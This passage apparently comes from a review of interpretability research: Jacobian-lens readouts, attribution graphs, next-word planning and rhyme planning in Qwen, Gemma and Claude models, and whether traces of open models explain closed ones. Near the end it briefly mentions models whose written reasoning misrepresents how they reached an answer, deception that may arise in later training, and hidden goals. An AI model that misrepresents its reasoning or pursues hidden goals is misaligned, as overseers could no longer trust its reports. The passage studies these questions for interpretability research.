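I think the evidence for similar stages is better than the evidence against new computation. A linear map can predict most of a vector and still miss a small part that matters. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-lens part of a concept's vector typically accounted for 6 to 7% of its variance, but swapping that part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. J-lens readouts from Claude Opus 4.5 also conflict with the claim that models don't build on intermediate results, because the steps of a calculation appeared in order at increasing depth. Opus is a newer model, and a readout is weaker evidence than an intervention, but the swaps of "spider" and "ant" in Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that later layers use intermediate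 results.

A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), found the same underuse of later layers in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length. It also calls for better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems alone, the models learned to use more depth for later steps. The pattern in Llama may therefore come from its training on general text, and not only from its architecture.

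### Planning the next word but one

Hanna and Ameisen found a clearer change with size in Qwen3 models. One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model needs some information about the noun before it can choose "an" over "a". They call this planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

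All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The 0.6B and 1.7B models wrote "a" even when "an" was correct, the 4B and 8B models got "an" right some of the time, and the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time. In a related task, the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they didn't simply lack the answer.

In the 14B model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had gotten right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases it had gotten wrong. Multiplying random features didn't help. Amplifying planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer planning features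 were active than when they got it right. The two smallest models rarely had any active planning features, though their separately trained transcoders could have missed some.

The "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" mostly through other features. When the researchers amplified the "accountant" features while freezing all others, the effect was much weaker.

Longer plans were rare. The 14B model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models didn't adapt the rest of the second line to lead up to it. When the researchers removed the last word and kept the new rhyme features active, the original line led to the new rhyme about as often as the altered line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, chose "rabbit"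 in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. Its size isn't public, so we can't tell from this comparison how large a model has to be to plan a whole line.

### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller Anthropic model on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For each paragraph and its translation, they counted the features active in both languages and divided by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model, and the difference between the models was especially clear for pairs of languages with different scripts.

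This suggests that larger models rely more on concepts that don't depend on the language. But the comparison covers only two models, each with its own dictionary, and differences between the dictionaries could account for part of the gap. Text in two languages can also activate the same features even if the model uses them differently in each language.

### Is size the right variable?

Some changes that seem to come from a model's size may be more closely related to its ability. Hu and colleagues measured how similarly context shifts word vectors in Qwen2.5-32B and in other models. This similarity correlated at 0.78 with a model's MMLU score but only 0.31 with its number of parameters. On a second measure, which compares the main directions of these shifts, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.67.

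Hu and colleagues point out that more capable models may also have better training data. The comparison also includes smaller Qwen2.5 models, which may resemble the reference model, Qwen2.5-32B, simply because they belong to the same family.

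## Can traces of open models explain closed ones?

Almost every tracing method needs a model's internal values, and the developers of the most widely used models don't release them. Anthropic can trace Claude, but outsiders can't repeat those traces or make their own. They can only trace an open model and hope that the closed one works similarly. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested one kind of similarity, whether the same parts of a prompt influence the answer in open and closed models.

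### Comparing models through an API

The study covers eleven models from four families. Four are Llama models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 4 Maverick, and four are Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other three are closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues ran the larger Llama models through hosted services, so they had internal values for only five of the eleven models.

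All four tasks have a short list of possible answers. BoolQ asks true-or-false questions about a passage, and WinoGrande asks which of two options fits a blank. ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RACE is a reading test with four options per question.

An API that reports log-probabilities lets us measure a model's preference between two answers. If it returns −0.22 for "True" and −1.61 for "False", the difference is 1.39, so the model assigns "True" about four times the probability of "False". This difference equals the logit difference because the softmax's normalizing constant cancels. The method only works if both tokens are on the short list that the API returns, which is why the tasks have so few possible answers.

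To find out what the preference depends on, Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured the preference again. If ℓ(*x*) is the logit difference for a prompt *x*, the attribution of sentence *i* is

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

If deleting a sentence lowers the difference from 1.39 to 0.2, its attribution is 1.19. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the preferences across all prompts and the attributions across all sentences, then squared both correlations. Each squared correlation, r², is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's, even if they are always twice as large.

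For the five models with internal values, they also compared how much attention each sentence received and how its deletion changed the normalised final vector. If this vector changes by Δ*z*, and *v* is the direction that separates the two answers, then

$$\Delta\ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

The effect on the answer thus depends on both the size of the change and its direction.

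### Similar answers, less similar reasons

The table gives the median agreement on BoolQ, which has 3,270 prompts with 27,516 sentences or other segments to delete.

| What the researchers compared | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between the answers | all eleven | 0.72 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | all eleven | 0.45 |
| Average attention to each sentence | five open | 0.90 |
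| Size of the change in the final vector | five open | 0.84 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer direction | five open | 0.20 |
| One model's attention and another's deletion effects | five open, compared with all eleven | 0.002 |

The score of 0.45 reflects real agreement, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Noise doesn't explain the score, since repeated measurements of the same model agreed at 0.91 or better and shuffled attributions scored 0.18.

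The best match was between two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 0.96 for answers and 0.83 for deletion effects. Models from the same family didn't always match well, though. The smallest Qwen agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, which are from different families, reached 0.85 on answers.

Attention patterns were similar in all five open models, but they were almost no help in identifying which sentences mattered. A head's attention weight shows where it reads from but not what it copies or how that affects the answer. Deleting a sentence also changed the final vector by similar amounts in different models, but whether the change pointed towards an answer varied between models.

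Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion", because the measurements that need internal access were less informative about causes than deletions, which need only an API. The finding applies only to the internal measurements they made, such as average attention. They didn't compare circuits or patching results, which are much better evidence about causes.

When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median agreement on deletion effects fell to 0.17. A stand-in is therefore more useful for identifying important sentences than important words. On the other tasks, too, models usually agreed more on answers than on deletion effects. Overall, this was true in 360 of 385 comparisons.

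### Why the gap reverses

The choice of prompts affects how much more similar models are in their answers than in the reasons behind them. This gap therefore may not show that models generally give the same answers for different reasons.

| BoolQ prompts | Agreement on answers | Agreement on deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "True" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "False" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
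| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Suppose two models' logit differences average +4 when the answer is "True" and −4 when it is "False", and vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Over all prompts, the r² between the models is 0.89, even though their logit differences are uncorrelated within each group. Deletion effects aren't inflated in this way, because each compares two versions of the same prompt, so the offset of 4 cancels.

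Much of the 0.72 therefore reflects agreement on which answer is right, not on how strongly the evidence supports it. Keeping only prompts that both models got right leaves much less variation in their preferences, which by itself tends to lower r², so the last two rows don't show that models agree better on reasons than on answers. Chlenski and colleagues present the reversal as a useful diagnostic. Agreement on the deletion effects changes much less than agreement on answers, so the more dependable finding is that models share roughly half of the variation in deletion effects.

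### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average over all prompts can hide cases where an open model is a good stand-in for a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open match for GPT-4o, identified the sentence of the passage that mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified it 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

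The same pattern appeared with other targets and with Llama 3.1 8B as the stand-in. Choosing prompts by how confident the stand-in was in its answer did not help. A stand-in thus seems most reliable when the evidence is concentrated in one place, and in those cases a person could often find it by reading the passage.

The study covers only questions with a few fixed answers, while most people use language models to write longer text. Deleting a sentence can leave an odd prompt, and the oddness itself can change the answer. Two models can also depend on the same sentence but process it differently, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they share a mechanism. The closed models it covers are now old, and Claude and GPT-5 are missing because their APIs don't return log-probabilities.

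### Attribution graphs after Claude

Other researchers have also looked in open models for what Anthropic first found in Claude. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that replications in small models reproduced many of the original results. The graphs were generally sensible but had gaps and uninterpretable parts, and the behaviours were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

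The evidence for similarity across models is strongest for multi-step recall. Hanna and Ameisen consider the circuits for it in Gemma 2 2B similar to Claude's, and ADAG found a comparable route from Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B. Models from three developers apparently answer such questions in broadly the same way, which makes it more plausible that other closed models do too.

Rhyme planning is a much less successful case. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, before it starts the second line. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tried the carrot line on Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Suppressing the "habit"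 features in Claude changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but in Gemma it didn't.

Qwen3 14B also seems to retrieve the rhyme late. Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "near the end of a line" activate partway through the second line. These features cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyming sound.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Claude's mechanism in four Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin suppressed the features for a poem's natural rhyme at the line break, injected a feature for another word, and let the model write the whole last line. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not reliably change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which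 begins with the injected word and still ends in the original rhyme.

Jacopin found these features by looking for ones that promote particular words, whereas Anthropic traced its features back from an actual completion. The search could have missed features that hold a plan. Jacopin therefore ran another test on Gemma that needed no features:

1. Write two poems that are identical up to the third line except for that line's last word, which sets a different rhyme.
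2. Run the model on one poem and store the residual-stream vectors at the line break.
3. Put these vectors into the run on the other poem, at every layer.
4. Let the model write the fourth line.

The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, and the experiment would have detected a rate of about 1.4%. This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't rely on a plan stored at the line break, but it is not evidence against the finding in Claude, a much larger model. Researchers who had only Gemma to study could easily have concluded that language models don't plan rhymes, so a negative result from a small open model is very weak evidence about a large closed one.

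### The Jacobian lens outside Claude

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He and two collaborators repeated several of Anthropic’s experiments on Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted a Jacobian lens on 25 text sequences.

| Finding in Claude | Result in Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| The lens reveals the concept behind foreign-language or misspelled words | Held |
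| Telling the model to think about a concept makes it appear in the lens | Held moderately well |
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak effect |
| Swapping the hidden step of a two-step question changes the answer | Unclear, because swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| The lens reveals planned rhymes and steps of a calculation | Not reproduced |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and suggests the failures may come from experimental mistakes or from Qwen being a weaker model. The two-step questions may also have been too easy, with overlapping vectors for the hidden step and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris".

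*JLence*, an independent project, tested the lens on Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B parameters) and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B). It reports that five of six findings held, but those six came from a blog post that had already tried the method on small models, so the project does not directly test Anthropic's results. In Gemma 2 9B, the lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 on a two-step question about the Eiffel Tower, six layers before the logit lens did. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency.

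The sixth finding, selectivity, did not hold. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes selectivity as such swaps affecting Claude's flexible reasoning but not routine tasks. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French", Claude kept writing in Spanish, but the smaller models in *JLence* continued in French. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing France with China also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing.

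Removing 40 of the lens's main directions from that Gemma model lowered its score on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing random directions lowered it by 32%. The project attributes the difference from Claude to model size. But the project also chose directions differently than Anthropic did, so size may not be the whole explanation.

*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It mainly tested whether the Jacobian lens recovers the model's own next token, which the lens also did poorly in Claude. The more relevant result is that the lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have done better.

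### The case for studying open models

The best argument for open models is that other people can check the work. Jacopin ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card and published the code and data. In the process, Jacopin discovered that an earlier analysis had used activations from the wrong place in the model and reported rhyme features at the end of the prompt whose true activations were exactly zero. Outsiders can't look for such mistakes in Anthropic's rhyme experiment. They also can't match it exactly, because Anthropic didn't publish how strongly it changed the features.

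The tools are also easy to get, and Hanna and colleagues made it possible to trace small models on free online hardware.

Some developers also release checkpoints from training. Researchers used Pythia's checkpoints to watch attention heads take on a role and later lose it. They couldn't do this for a closed model if they had only its final weights.

Open models are also worth understanding in their own right, whether or not they resemble Claude or GPT, because many people use them.

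### The case against relying on them

Size is the most obvious problem. Jacopin estimates that the models in the rhyme experiments are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size. Researchers can now narrow this gap by using lenses on larger open models. Nanda's group briefly tried one on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and fitting it on four sequences took about an hour on eight H200 chips. Attribution graphs built from learned features are harder to scale up because few open transcoders exist for large models, though researchers can trace a model's own neurons instead.

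Researchers can't trace a behaviour in an open model that doesn't have it. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't study some of the more complex cases from Claude, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, because Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such tasks. They also suspect that models learn to plan separately for each task rather than through one general mechanism. If so, finding planning in one task wouldn't show that the same model plans in another, let alone that a different model does.

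Developers use different data and methods to turn a base model into an assistant, and larger open models won't remove these differences. According to Dehaene and colleagues, Anthropic found that this later training adds the assistant's point of view to representations that already existed in the base model. An open model with similar abilities could therefore be a good stand-in for a closed one when studying how it recalls facts, but a poor one when studying how it decides to refuse a request. The behaviours that matter most for safety, such as deception, may depend heavily on this later training.

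Finally, in Jacopin's experiments, the strength of the effect depended more on the set of transcoders than on the model, and varied by more than six orders of magnitude between sets. Someone who compared an open model with Claude using different sets could mistake this variation for a difference in how the models work.

### What an outsider can claim today

Outsiders can test which parts of a prompt affect a closed model's answer without using an open model as a stand-in. If the API returns log-probabilities, they can delete a sentence from the prompt and measure how those values change. If it doesn't, they can estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers. With 1,000 samples and two possible answers, the estimated logit difference has a standard error of about 0.08 when one answer has a probability of 0.8. At a probability of 0.999, the standard error rises to about 1, so sampling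 is of little use when the model almost always gives the same answer.

Researchers can use an open model to decide what to test on a closed one. If a trace of Qwen suggests that one sentence determines the answer, they can delete that sentence from GPT-4o's prompt and see whether its answer changes. A change would support the claim that GPT-4o also depends on the sentence, but not that it uses the same heads or features.

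Claims about the intermediate steps of a closed model are harder to support. An outsider can reasonably say that a closed model probably recalls facts in several steps, because researchers have found this in Claude and in open models from different developers. The claim is stronger if it predicts unusual errors that then appear in the closed model. It is still an inference from other models, though. Only the developer, or someone with the same access, can test it by changing the model's internal values.

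Nobody can currently use an open model to show that a closed one lacks a mechanism. For example, finding no sign of a hidden goal in a trace of Llama provides almost no evidence about whether GPT or Claude has one.
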